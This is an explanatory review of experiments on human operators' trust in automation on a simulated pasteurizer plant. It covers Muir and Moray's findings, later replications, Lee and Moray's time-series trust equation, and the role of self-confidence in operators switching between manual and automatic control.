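Muir had expected predictability to matter most at first, then dependability, and finally faith. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a paper on the later replication work, reports that the results suggested the opposite.

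According to Jieun Lee, the original analysis used the operators' ratings from three points: the first training session, the last training session, and the last run on the plant that had exact control and an accurate display. At each point, a stepwise regression identified the rating that best predicted overall trust. The procedure starts with the strongest predictor and adds another only if it improves the prediction enough. Faith was the best predictor at the first point, dependability at the second, and predictability at the third.

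At the first training session, operators who expected the pump to cope with future situations also tended to say they trusted it, and those who doubted that it would cope tended to say they did not. Their views on how predictable the pump was were a weaker predictor of their trust. Although faith was the best predictor, the operators did not necessarily have great faith in the pump.

In couples, faith is supposed to develop last because it needs a long history to build on. Operators on their first day had no such history with the pump, but unlike people meeting a stranger, they had a manual that described the plant and the pump's purpose. They could also assume that someone had designed the pump to work. This gave them some basis for a general expectation about the pump well before they had enough evidence to judge whether it behaved consistently. Faith of this kind is closer to an initial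 guess than to the emotional security that Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had in mind.

The experiment may have made predictability matter more to operators by the end. Unless they used the properly working plant first, they had already met pumps that were wrong in several ways, some of them random. After that, consistency would be an obvious thing to look for in a pump, even one that worked perfectly.

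There are good reasons to treat the reversal with caution. If the original analysis used one questionnaire per operator at each point, as the replication did, each regression compared three predictors using only six data points. The three ratings were also closely related, a problem that Muir and Moray acknowledged. In a sample this small, one operator marking a line a few millimetres further along could change which predictor came first. The same weakness would have applied if the results had matched the order Muir predicted.

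The participants' backgrounds may also have affected the results. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, a later replication paper, notes that the original operators were engineering majors, which is why the replication included a second group of engineering students. People who understand pumps and heaters could predict what a new controller will do from its description alone, while others might have to watch it first. If so, the order in which the three qualities matter would depend on the operator, and an experiment with six engineering majors could not establish a general rule.

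## Do Muir and Moray's findings replicate?

Only some of Muir and Moray's findings have replicated. When researchers reran the experiment on a rebuilt plant, operators again trusted the pump less when its display varied at random, and their trust again grew while its control was exact. But faith was not the best predictor of trust at the start, and responsibility predicted trust better than competence did. The two reruns with detailed results had usable data from only nine and ten operators. They cast doubt on the original order of faith, dependability and predictability, but are too small to establish another order.

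### Counting the experiments

Three papers and a thesis describe the reruns, and some of their data overlap. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a 2018 conference paper, presents a plan but no results. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) reported the first rerun in *Revisiting human-machine trust*. Its findings match those of Study I in Jieun Lee's thesis. In both, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, and operators used automatic control more than manual control.

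*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, published by the same group in 2022, reports two experiments. The second, on engineering students, matches Study III in the thesis, where Jieun Lee cites the paper as under review. The first is probably a separate experiment with its own operators, because the abstract refers to the 2021 work as earlier research and the result is different. Dependability predicted trust best at first, and predictability and faith mattered later. So there are probably three reruns, and the thesis describes two of them in detail.

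FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists only the 2021 paper as a replication of *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. It records the outcome as "failed". No further rerun of the plant experiment seems to have appeared between 2023 and 2026.

### Study I and Study III

Study I began with twelve male students, seven of them from engineering. Jieun Lee dropped the data from three who let the main vat run empty during the main experiment. The other nine each completed four runs on all nine plants, which gave 324 sets of ratings. Lee had calculated that ten operators, one more than she ended up with, would give her a more than 80 percent chance of detecting the original link between faith and early trust. Testing whether faith predicts trust better than dependability does would take many more people than testing whether it predicts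 trust at all.

Study III began with twelve engineering undergraduates, six women and six men, and lost two for the same reason. The other ten did only one run on each plant. Their training was also shorter, taking 4.5 sessions on average compared with 9.7 in Study I. It ended when a participant averaged 80 or had completed seven sessions.

| | Muir and Moray | Study I | Study III |
|---|---|---|---|
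| Operators analyzed | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Best predictor of trust after first training session | Faith | Dependability | Dependability |
| Best predictor after last training session | Dependability | Dependability | Faith |
| Best predictor on the plant without faults | Predictability | Dependability | Dependability |
| Competence or responsibility | Competence | Responsibility | Responsibility |
| Trust by type of control | Exact, then constant error, then variable error | No significant effect | No significant effect |
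| Trust by type of display | Accurate, then constant error, then variable error | Accurate above variable error | Accurate above variable error |
| Trust over four runs | Grew with exact control or constant error | Grew with exact control or variable error | Not tested |
| Time in automatic mode | 11.67% | 63.87% | 26.86% |
| Average score | 97.3 | 93.58 | 87.45 |

### Wrong displays and growing trust

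In Study I, operators' overall trust averaged 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it varied at random. In Study III it fell from 84 to 75, according to the averages for the individual plants. (The text of the thesis gives 88 and 84 for this comparison, which can't be right, because no plant averaged as high as 88.)

Neither result is strong by itself. The effect of the display has a p-value of .04 in both studies. In Study I, the direct comparison between accurate and random displays also has a p-value of about .04, which rises to about .13 after correction for three comparisons. The finding is still credible because random display errors lowered trust by eight or nine points in two separate groups, and had also lowered it in the original experiment.

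Study III also supports the original finding that distrust in one function of the pump spreads to another. Operators rated their trust in the pump's control at 81 when the display was accurate and at 69 when the display varied at random, although a display error doesn't change the flow. Study I found no such effect.

The finding that trust grows with experience also held, at least when the pump's control was exact. Operators in Study I rated their trust in these pumps at 77.5 on average after the first run and 81.7 after the fourth, a difference that remains significant after correction. Some of these plants had faulty displays, but the pumps delivered what the operators requested. Later experiments on other tasks had much the same results. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites several in which trust rose after automation succeeded and fell after it failed.

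It is less clear which faults stop trust from growing. In the original experiment, trust grew when the control error was constant but not when it was variable. In Study I, trust grew with the variable error but not with the constant one, although the growth was only about 3.5 points and would not be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Control faults

Neither rerun found a significant effect of control faults on overall trust, but the averages for the individual plants suggest a pattern. In both reruns, trust was about 76 when the control had a constant error, and 80 or 81 when it was exact or its error varied at random. The constant error also lowered the average output score the most, from about 95 to 91 in Study I and from about 89 to 84 in Study III, while the variable error hardly lowered it. These operators may have judged the pump by its effect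 on the milk, whereas Muir and Moray's operators trusted the variable pump least even though its errors did little damage.

The faults in the rebuilt plant may also have been too small to notice. Jieun Lee did not know the original pump's default rate, because the 1996 paper gives 20 litres per second in a table of sample values but 80 in a picture of the plant. She chose 20, so her variable error typically moved the flow by 0.4 litres per second, whereas the same percentage of 80 would be 1.6. In interviews after Study I, nine of the twelve operators said they had noticed errors, but they could not tell control errors from display errors. The missing effect is therefore weak evidence about how operators would respond to a control fault they could see.

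### Competence or responsibility?

In Study I, responsibility accounted for 76 percent of the variation in overall trust and competence for 62 percent. Responsibility was the better predictor in eight of the nine plants. In Study III it was the better predictor in seven, but some of those figures are doubtful. The table gives −0.54 for a share of variation explained, which is impossible, and in one of the seven plants competence is the better predictor by the other figures.

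Jieun Lee suggests that operators who leave the pump in automatic mode judge it differently. The competence question is whether the pump produces the requested flow, but operators don't request a flow in automatic mode. The responsibility question is whether the pump maintains the system's volume, which operators can check by looking at the vat. In Study I, responsibility was the better predictor for the three operators who used only automatic mode, and competence was better for the three who used only manual mode, but these groups are too small to show much. Study III counts against the explanation, because its operators mostly ran the pump by hand and responsibility was still the better predictor.

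A simpler explanation is that the two questions overlap too much to separate, as they did in the original experiment. In Study I, the correlations between answers to the two questions ranged from 0.64 to 0.97 across the nine plants.

Muir's theory does not require competence to matter most in every context. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* explains that the expectations in her definition of trust may need different weights in different contexts. However, her prediction about competence did not hold in the reruns.

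### Why the regressions cannot settle the order

In Study I, dependability was the best predictor of trust at all three of the original measuring points, and also just after operators first tried automatic mode. In Study III it was the best predictor at every point except the end of training, when faith was. Study II in the thesis used a driving simulator with partly automated steering and speed control, and dependability was generally the best predictor there too. The reruns clearly failed to reproduce the original result that faith comes first. Jieun Lee goes further and concludes that trust develops from dependability, which is much harder to show with this method.

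Stepwise regression singles out the predictor with the highest correlation, even when the others are almost as high. After the first training session of Study I, dependability accounted for 92 percent of the variation in overall trust and predictability for 83 percent (correlations of 0.96 and 0.91). With nine people, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.91 runs from about 0.62 to 0.98, which includes dependability's 0.96. The ratings also overlapped so much that when Jieun Lee left dependability out, predictability and faith together still accounted for 84 percent of the variation.

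The procedure will also tend to produce a sequence of winners even if there are no stages. Suppose that all three qualities are equally related to trust, and that chance alone decides which appears most strongly related each time. Over three measuring points there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely sequences, and six of them have a different winner at each point, so an apparent progression through three stages would occur 22 percent of the time. Real ratings are not independent from one session to the next, so the true figure would differ, but a pattern like the original one could easily arise by chance.

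Jieun Lee also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better an equation fits the data with a given predictor than without it. In Study I, when operators had just tried automatic mode, the Bayes factor for dependability was about 97 times that for faith. After the first training session, it was less than twice that for predictability. When faith was the best predictor in Study III, its Bayes factor was 50, only slightly higher than the 45 for predictability. So there is fairly good evidence that dependability is closely related to overall trust, but very little that one quality replaces another as the best predictor of trust as operators gain experience.

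The wording may explain why dependability did so well. Operators were asked how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", which is close to asking whether they trust it. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna thought that dependability probably came closest to the common understanding of trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust questionnaires, also points out that the outcome is a single rating. Each rating is one mark on a line, so there are no other answers to average out a careless one.

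These regressions compare operators with one another, whereas the theory is about how one person's trust changes. A high correlation for faith on the first day does not show that any operator based trust on faith then and on something else later. The third measuring point also isn't necessarily the latest, because the plants came in random order in Study III. Some operators may have used the plant without faults early in the main experiment and others near the end.

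To test the order properly, researchers would need several questions about each quality, many more operators, and an analysis of how each person's ratings change over time. Asking several questions about each quality is feasible. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) combined data from 129 students in four flight-simulation experiments. One of the questionnaires had several questions each on performance, process and purpose, the later counterparts of Muir's three stages, and the answers formed three distinct factors. The analysis did not test which factor comes first.

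The later categories also do not match the original questions exactly. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) groups dependability with understandability under "process", but Muir and Moray's dependability question is not about whether the operator understands the pump. A study could therefore find process important without confirming their result for dependability.

Some researchers have also cited the original result backwards. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* describes trust as developing from predictability to dependability to faith and reports that Muir found this model valid for automation. Her results suggested the reverse order, and the reruns support neither order.

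### Why did operators use automatic mode more?

Operators in both reruns used automatic mode much more than the original operators did. Jieun Lee suggests that three decades of living with automation have made people more willing to rely on it, and she offers the same explanation for the importance of dependability. But a change between generations cannot explain why operators in one of her two studies used automatic mode more than twice as much as those in the other, because the studies took place within a few years of each other, at the same university and on the same simulated plant.

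These averages are unstable because many operators picked one mode and stayed with it. In Study I, three operators never used automatic mode and three used only automatic mode. In Study III, average use of automatic mode in the plant without faults was 30 percent, with a standard deviation of 48.3 points. Exactly these figures would result if three of the ten operators left the pump in automatic mode for the whole run and the other seven never used it. If one more operator had used automatic mode throughout, the average would have been ten points higher.

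Because operators differed this much, the 95 percent confidence interval for average use runs from about 28 to 99 percent in Study I and from zero to about 58 percent in Study III. The thesis still reports a very large difference between Study I and the original experiment, with a t-value of 50. That test compares the averages of the nine plants in each study, which are very similar within a study, and does not account for the much larger differences between operators.

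Culture is another possible explanation, since Muir worked in Canada and Jieun Lee's participants were students in Japan. Jieun Lee cites research by Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994) in which Japanese people expressed less trust in others than Americans did. If that carried over to machines, the Japanese operators should have used automatic mode less, but they used it more. Culture and translation could still affect how people fill in a rating scale. The Japanese word for trust, *shinrai*, is also the root of the technical term for reliability, *shinraisei*. Depending on the translator's choice of words, questions about trust and dependability may therefore sound even more alike in Japanese than in English. Asking bilingual operators to complete both versions would show whether the wording affects the ratings.

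Differences in pay and training are at least as plausible. Muir and Moray's operators could earn a bonus, while those in the reruns received a flat 2,460 yen per session. Without a bonus, operators have less reason to try hard at manual control or to work out what is wrong with a pump, which would fit both the lower scores and the greater use of automatic mode. In interviews after Study I, operators said the task was hard and that they expected automatic mode to score better than they could by hand.

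Training does not easily explain the difference between the reruns. The operators in Study III had less practice and scored lower, which should have given them more reason to leave the pump in automatic mode, yet they used that mode less. Jieun Lee had predicted this from their engineering background. That background may explain how much they used the controller, but it does not explain why the original result about faith failed to replicate, because these engineering students' trust also began with dependability.

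Trust itself correlated only weakly with time in automatic mode, at 0.31 across all the runs in Study I and 0.09 in Study III. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, and even that test treats repeated runs by the same person as independent. An operator who always runs the pump by hand may trust one plant much more than another but will spend no time in automatic mode with either.

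## How does trust change after a fault?

Operators' trust drops in the trial where a fault occurs, then takes several trials to recover. John Lee and Neville Moray showed this in their 1992 *Ergonomics* paper by having operators rate their trust after every trial on the pasteurizer plant. They used the ratings to derive an equation that predicts trust from its previous level, the plant's output and the size of any fault. But trust did not explain when operators switched between manual and automatic control, so Lee and Moray proposed that self-confidence matters too.

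### Sixty trials on one plant

Lee and Moray followed operators through a much longer series of trials on one plant than Muir and Moray had, to see how trust changes over time. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, each operator completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. The operator could set each of the plant's two pumps and its heater to manual or automatic control. Patton reports 18 operators, three times as many as in either of Muir and Moray's experiments.

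The pump worked properly until trial 26, when it responded inaccurately for one trial. It failed again around trial 40, and this second fault continued. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, describe it as lasting for all the trials of one day. If each day had 20 trials, the last day began with trial 41, so the two accounts may differ by one trial. The design shows how trust responds to both a brief fault and a continuing one.

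The faults came in four sizes: 15, 20, 30 and 35 percent. These figures come from *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report by Raeth and Reising (1998) that adapts Lee and Moray's work for fighter cockpits. Lee and Moray both reviewed it. An operator who asked for 20 litres per second would get 17 or 23 with the smallest fault, and 13 or 27 with the largest. Moray told Raeth and Reising that each fault was a constant error plus random variation, so the flow varied around these averages.

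Such faults are far larger than the errors in Jieun Lee's rebuilt plant, and Lee and Moray's operators almost certainly noticed them. But because each fault combined a constant error with a random one, the experiment cannot show which type of error damaged trust more.

Operators gave ratings on a ten-point scale. They were instructed to "assess the plant's performance based on four criteria", namely predictability, dependability, faith and trust. Dekarske and colleagues point out that this wording may have encouraged people to tie their trust to performance and ignore outside causes. Operators also rated the plant as a whole, although they had three separate controllers to trust or distrust.

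### The course of trust

Trust grew slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply when it failed, both in the single bad trial and at the start of the continuous fault. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes the growth as mild and the drops as large.

Trust did not return to its old level as soon as the pump worked again. John Lee reports in his dissertation that the effects of both kinds of fault spread over several trials. Operators regained their trust over the good trials that followed the single bad one. Jieun Lee also found in her experiments that people recover the trust they lose to a fault once the machine works without errors.

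Trust recovered partially during the continuous fault, even though the pump was still delivering the wrong flow. Operators may have learned to work around the fault, for example by asking for less than they needed when the pump delivered too much, which would have improved the plant's output. Or they may have got used to the fault, so that it stopped lowering their trust. Lee and Moray's equation allows for the first explanation but not the second.

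### Why an ordinary regression was not enough

Lee and Moray began with an ordinary linear regression. As *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* explains, this identified two influences on trust: whether a fault occurred, and how well the plant performed, measured as its total output divided by its total input. (The review describes the liquid as orange juice and not milk, which makes no difference to the task.)

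The regression predicted trust from the current trial alone. Suppose an operator runs the plant on trial 20, after many good trials, and again on trial 27, right after the fault on trial 26. If the pump works and the output is the same both times, the regression predicts the same trust. But the operator will probably trust the plant less on trial 27 because of the fault.

Ignoring the past also causes a statistical problem. Ordinary regression assumes that its errors are independent, so that an unexpectedly low rating on one trial doesn't make another more likely on the next. But if an operator is still wary after a fault, several ratings in a row will fall below the prediction. The regression treats them as independent evidence, which makes its estimates look more certain than they are.

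A time-series model accounts for the order of the observations. The simplest kind, an autoregressive model, predicts a variable from its own earlier values. For example, tomorrow's temperature is usually close to today's, so a forecast can start from today's reading and adjust it for new information such as an approaching cold front.

Lee and Moray used a more general model, called an autoregressive moving average vector (ARMAV) model. "Vector" means that several variables enter the equation together, here trust, performance and faults. "Moving average" usually refers to random disturbances that carry over from earlier trials, though their final equation contains only the current trial's disturbance. They called the result a trust transfer function, a term from control engineering for how a system responds over time to an input, such as the turning of a valve.

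### Building the equation

The starting point is that an operator's trust after a trial consists of part of the trust from the trial before, plus new evidence:

trust now = 0.57 × trust before + new evidence

The number 0.57 comes from Lee and Moray's data and measures the inertia of trust. At zero, operators would judge the plant afresh after every trial, and the closer the number is to one, the longer an old impression lasts. At 0.57, if nothing else happens, an operator whose trust is 2 points below its usual level will be 1.14 points below it after one trial and 0.65 points below after two. About 6 percent of the gap remains after five trials.

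If new evidence adds the same amount of trust on every trial, trust settles at the level where that amount equals the 43 percent of old trust lost per trial. Evidence worth 3.92 points per trial therefore gives a settled trust of 3.92 ÷ 0.43, or about 9.1.

The new evidence comes from performance and faults. Good output adds to trust and a fault subtracts from it. Lee and Moray also included the previous trial's performance and fault, which gives the general form:

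T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

Here T is trust, P is performance, F is the fault, t is the current trial and t−1 is the previous one. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults. The three φ terms set how much each variable's previous value matters, and a(t) is whatever the equation cannot predict on that trial.

With the values that Raeth and Reising give, and leaving out the unpredictable part, the equation becomes:

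T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − (0.062 × 0.210) P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + (0.740 × 0.400) F(t−1)

Trust runs from 1 to 10 and performance from 0 to 100. The fault term is coded as 0 for no fault and as 1, 2, 3 and 4 for faults of 15, 20, 30 and 35 percent. Multiplying out the brackets gives the previous trial's performance a weight of −0.013 and its fault a weight of +0.296.

By these weights, even the smallest fault immediately lowers trust as much as a 12-point fall in output does. This drop is in addition to the effect of any output lost to the fault, which has its own term. Operators therefore seem to have reacted to the fault itself as well as to the lost product, much as Muir and Moray's operators lost trust in a pump whose errors did little harm.

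The previous-fault term has a plus sign because it offsets part of the trust loss that the inertia term carries forward. A fault with code 1 lowers trust by 0.74, and inertia alone would carry 0.42 of that into the next trial. The previous-fault term restores 0.30, leaving a loss of about 0.13. The correction for performance works the same way but is weaker. One trial later, about 17 percent of a fault's direct effect remains, compared with about 36 percent of the effect of a change in output.

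Lee and Moray's equation includes only the current and previous trials because adding earlier ones did not improve the fit. Moray told Raeth and Reising that they first fitted the equation using only the current trial, then added earlier trials one at a time. The previous trust rating already reflects any remaining effect of older experience, so the result doesn't mean that operators forgot everything before the previous trial.

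### One fault, trial by trial

The table applies the equation to a single 30 percent fault, which has code 3. It uses the published coefficients, but the output figures are invented for illustration. The plant's output is 80 except on trial 26, when the fault lowers it to 70.

| Trial | Carried over from previous trust | Output now | Previous output | Fault now | Previous fault | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
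| 25 | 5.19 | +4.96 | −1.04 | 0 | 0 | 9.11 |
| 26 (fault) | 5.19 | +4.34 | −1.04 | −2.22 | 0 | 6.27 |
| 27 | 3.58 | +4.96 | −0.91 | 0 | +0.89 | 8.51 |
| 28 | 4.85 | +4.96 | −1.04 | 0 | 0 | 8.77 |
| 29 | 5.00 | +4.96 | −1.04 | 0 | 0 | 8.92 |
| 30 | 5.08 | +4.96 | −1.04 | 0 | 0 | 9.00 |

(The row for trial 27 is out by 0.01 because of rounding.)

On trial 26, trust drops by 2.84 points, 2.22 from the fault itself and 0.62 from the lower output. On trial 27, the pump works again and trust regains more than 2 points. The rest of the recovery is slower, with each trial closing 43 percent of the remaining gap. On trial 30, trust is still about a tenth of a point below its level before the fault.

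So the equation spreads the effect of a fault over several trials, but very unevenly. If operators took longer than this to regain trust, it was probably because the output had not recovered. An operator who has reset the steam to cope with a faulty pump, for example, may need a trial or two to get the temperatures right again.

The slow growth of trust early in the experiment also depends on output. With output constant at 80, an operator who started with a trust of 5 would be within half a point of 9.1 after four trials. In the equation, trust keeps growing after that only if output keeps rising, as it does while people learn the job. At an output of 65, trust settles at about 7.4, and each additional 10 points of output raises that level by 1.1.

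### A fault that does not go away

If the same 30 percent fault continues and output stays at 70, trust falls to 6.27 on the first trial, as before, then to 5.67, 5.33 and 5.13, and approaches 4.9. Trust keeps falling because the fault and the low output recur on every trial, while the earlier, higher trust has less and less influence.

The equation produces a recovery in trust only if output improves. If the operator learns to compensate after four trials and brings output back up to 80, trust rises from 5.1 to about 6.0. That is still 3 points below its level before the fault, so the recovery is partial, as in the experiment.

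The equation cannot represent an operator getting used to a fault, because it gives a 30 percent fault the same weight on the twentieth trial as on the first. An experimenter could test whether people do get used to faults by programming the plant so that its output stayed low whatever the operator did. If trust still rose, better output could not be the cause.

### How far to trust the equation

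The fault codes are the equation's weakest part. Going from no fault to a 15 percent fault raises the code by one and lowers trust by 0.74 points, and so does going from 15 to 20 percent. Nothing suggests that operators saw these steps as equal. The codes also don't cover larger faults. Raeth and Reising needed a code for complete pump failure and chose 5, which makes it only slightly worse than a 35 percent error. John Lee advised them that 5 corresponded more plausibly to a fault of about 45 percent.

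The equation is also linear, so a fault lowers predicted trust by the same number of points whether the operator trusts the plant completely or hardly at all. It can predict trust above the top of the scale, such as 10.25 out of 10 at a steady output of 90. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* criticizes Lee and Moray for not explaining or testing why trust should be a simple weighted sum. The review adds that the equation may apply only to this experiment, because another task would need its own definitions of performance and fault.

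People's ratings tend to resemble their previous ratings, so an equation that includes the last rating will predict the next one fairly well even if its other terms are wrong. A close fit would therefore not be strong evidence that performance and faults work in the way the equation describes. The experiment's design provides better evidence about faults, because the experimenters chose when the pump would fail, and trust fell when it did. The effect of performance is harder to isolate because the experimenters did not control output, which depended partly on how well the operators ran the plant. An operator who lost trust might make needless adjustments that lowered output, in which case trust would affect performance as well as the other way round.

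The operators were also new to the plant. Someone who has run the same pump for ten years might treat one bad trial as a minor exception. Raeth and Reising tried to account for experience by replacing the previous trial with a weighted average of many past ones, in which old experience fades gradually for an experienced pilot and quickly for an inexperienced one. They based this on their reading of the literature and had no new data. Victor Riley, another researcher on automation use, told them that the original simulation ran much more slowly than military flying. A trial on the milk plant therefore can't be converted into seconds in a cockpit.

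Some later models of how trust changes over time give failures more weight than successes. In Lee and Moray's equation, a rise and a fall in output of the same size have equal and opposite effects on trust. Trust drops fast and grows slowly in their data because faults are large and sudden, whereas output improves a little at a time.

### What trust left unexplained

An equation for trust would be more useful if trust predicted what operators did. Muir and Moray's second experiment had suggested that it would. Patton lists correlations of −0.23, −0.18 and −0.17 for Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment. She does not say why there are three, but there is probably one for each of the plant's three automatic controllers.

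Taken at face value, the negative correlations mean that operators who trusted the plant more used its automatic controllers slightly less. Patton defines use as turning the automation on, and Lee and Moray measured it as the fraction of time a controller was engaged. The correlations would match Muir's prediction if "use" instead meant time in manual control.

The figures are too weak to support that conclusion. Trust accounts for only 3 to 5 percent of the variation in use. With 18 people, the 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of −0.23 runs from about −0.63 to 0.27, so the true correlation could well be zero or moderately positive. The three negative results also come from the same 18 people, so they are not independent confirmations.

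Patton treats the correlations as comparisons between people, which can differ from changes within one person. For example, an operator who likes manual control might rate her trust at 8 and use automatic control 20 percent of the time. After a fault, her trust falls to 5 and her use to 10 percent. A second operator prefers automatic control, and his trust falls from 6 to 3 and his use from 80 to 60 percent. Both use the automation less after losing trust in it, but the first operator uses it less than the second despite trusting it more. Stable preferences like these could hide a real effect of trust in the correlations, or even make it appear reversed.

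The way operators rated their trust may also have weakened the relationship. They rated the plant as a whole but chose a mode for each pump and for the heater separately. An operator who distrusted one pump might give the plant a low rating and still leave the other pump and the heater in automatic mode. Operators also gave their ratings after each trial, so a rating could only have influenced the choices they made in later trials.

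The nature of the fault may matter more than any of this. Raeth and Reising define the fault as the difference between the flow that the operator sets and the flow that the plant delivers. If the pump was at fault, switching to manual control would not have removed the error, but it would have let the operator correct for it. Whether switching was worthwhile depended on how well the operator could make that correction, which a rating of trust in the plant does not measure.

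Other studies have also found a gap between trust and use. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of many kinds of automation and found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was low on average. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A fault may therefore lower an operator's trust noticeably, but not enough to change what the operator does.

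Operators also responded differently to problems with automatic and manual control. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, a conference paper by Lee and Moray (1992), describes what they did when only one mode was affected. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators switched to manual. When disturbances impaired their manual control, very few switched to automatic, and the rest continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. The paper seems to draw on Lee's later experiments, because the faults affected each mode separately. A model based on trust in the automation can explain the first reaction, but it makes no prediction about the second situation, in which the automation still worked and the operator's own control failed.

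Lee and Moray concluded from the operators' reactions to faults that a model of the choice between automatic and manual control also needed a variable for the manual side, and they proposed self-confidence. Suppose that a fault lowers two operators' trust in the controller from 8 to 6. One rates her ability to run the pump manually at 5 and leaves the controller on. The other rates his at 7 and takes over. The trust transfer function predicts the same fall in trust for both, so the self-confidence ratings are needed to explain why only one of them switches. In the next experiment in his dissertation, Lee asked operators to rate both their trust and their self-confidence.

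## When do operators choose automatic over manual control?

Operators tend to leave a function in automatic mode when they trust the controller more than their own ability to do the job, and to run it by hand when they trust themselves more. John Lee and Neville Moray stated this rule in their 1994 paper, which reports the second of the four experiments in Lee's dissertation. They wrote trust as T and self-confidence as SC, so the rule predicts automatic control when T − SC is positive and manual control when it is negative.

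Lee and Moray meant this as a tendency, because they found two other influences. Operators tended to stay in the mode they had been using, and some preferred one mode regardless of their current ratings of trust and self-confidence. John Lee reports that a time-series model combining these influences with trust and self-confidence accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers.

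### Faults that affect only one mode

To test the rule, Lee and Moray needed trust and self-confidence to change separately. The pump fault in their first experiment was poorly suited to this, because switching to manual control did not remove it. A fault like that can lower both ratings. If trust drops from 8 to 6 and self-confidence from 7 to 5, the difference is still 1, and the rule predicts no change of mode. Faults that affect only one mode give clearer predictions:

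| What the fault impairs | Trust | Self-confidence | T − SC | Predicted move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic control only | Falls | Unchanged | Falls | Toward manual |
| Manual control only | Unchanged | Falls | Rises | Toward automatic |
| Both | Falls | Falls | Depends on which falls more | Unclear |

Faults that affect only manual control are the more informative test, because trust alone makes no prediction about them.

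In that test, reported in Lee and Moray's 1992 conference paper, very few operators responded to such faults by switching to automatic control, contrary to what the simple rule suggests. The effort of switching can't explain this, because engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as entering a manual command. Lee and Moray concluded that operators were biased toward persisting with manual control.

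Whether this counts against the rule depends on how the operators rated themselves. Some may have still believed they could handle the plant better than the controller, in which case they were wrong but their behavior fit the rule. If others admitted that the controller would do better and still kept controlling the plant by hand, the rule failed for them, and something else kept them in manual mode.

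The comparison with faults in the automation is also uneven. Those faults made automatic control impossible, so operators had little choice but to take over, whereas operators facing a disturbance in manual control could continue manually with difficulty. A fairer comparison would impair both modes equally and leave them usable.

Katrina See, who wrote the 2004 review of trust in automation with John Lee, ran an experiment in 2002 that came closer to this. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes the experiment and uses its data to test a computer model of operators' choices. Her 24 participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant, controlling a feedstock pump, a steam pump and a heater. They completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. The first day had six trials without faults. The second and third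 days each had six more without faults, then ten in which either automatic or manual control was faulty and the fault grew from trial to trial. Half the participants had the automatic faults first, and the others had the manual faults first.

When the automation became faulty, some operators switched to manual control, and more did so as the fault grew.

### How operators rated themselves and the plant

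Kelly and colleagues quote one of the questions on Lee and Moray's ten-point trust scale as "Overall, how much do you trust the system?" Operators also rated their self-confidence in controlling the plant manually. Subtracting one rating from the other only makes sense if a 7 for trust means roughly as much as a 7 for self-confidence.

Operators can usually judge automatic and manual control only by using each one. In See's experiment, every trial began in automatic mode, so participants always saw some of the automation's performance, but they could judge manual control only if they switched the automation off. A participant who stayed in automatic mode might never have discovered that manual control was faulty.

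The self-confidence ratings fit this explanation. Gao and Lee show the average ratings of six participants who experienced the manual faults first. Their self-confidence dropped only slightly when those faults occurred and recovered slightly afterwards. It later rose much more, when the automation failed and the participants ran the plant by hand. An experimenter can therefore lower trust quite easily by making the automation fail, but lowering the self-confidence of someone who isn't using manual control is harder.

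The later rise also means that self-confidence depends partly on which mode the operator chooses. An operator who takes over and copes well becomes more confident and so, by the rule, more likely to stay in manual mode. An operator who never takes over gets no such evidence and may keep underrating their own skill for a long time.

### Are trust and self-confidence distinct?

Before combining ratings of trust and self-confidence in a model, researchers need to check that the two measure different things. An operator might rate both high because they feel good about the plant in general, or both low because they are having a bad day. Both ratings would then measure general mood, and the difference between them would be little more than noise.

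Lee and Moray examined the ratings with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the technique in 1959. Suppose a clinic measures anxiety and depression, both by questionnaire and by a doctor's interview. The two measures of anxiety should agree closely, and more closely than the anxiety questionnaire agrees with the depression questionnaire. If the two questionnaires agree most closely, they probably measure how people fill in questionnaires.

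A researcher can make a similar comparison on the plant, which has three controllers. If operators' trust in the pump controller and their self-confidence in running the pump are related to use of that controller in opposite directions, the two ratings can't simply be measures of the same mood. But the check is weaker than in the clinic, because operators give both ratings about themselves and at the same moment, so any habit of marking high or low affects both.

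The ratings also respond to different events, which is better evidence that they are distinct. According to Kelly and colleagues, the models show that properties of the system, such as its real or apparent errors, reduce trust, while the operator's own experiences, such as accidents, reduce self-confidence. They add that system faults may also lower self-confidence if operators can't easily tell their own effect on the plant from the automation's. This is difficult on the milk plant, because an operator who leaves the pump in automatic mode may still be setting the steam by hand, so if the milk burns, either the automatic pump or the operator's steam setting could be the cause.

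*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* criticizes Lee and Moray, among others, for treating trust and self-confidence as independent. The paper argues that self-confidence is probably related to trust because it is closely related to actual ability. Two ratings can be related and still be distinct, just as height and weight are different quantities although taller people tend to weigh more.

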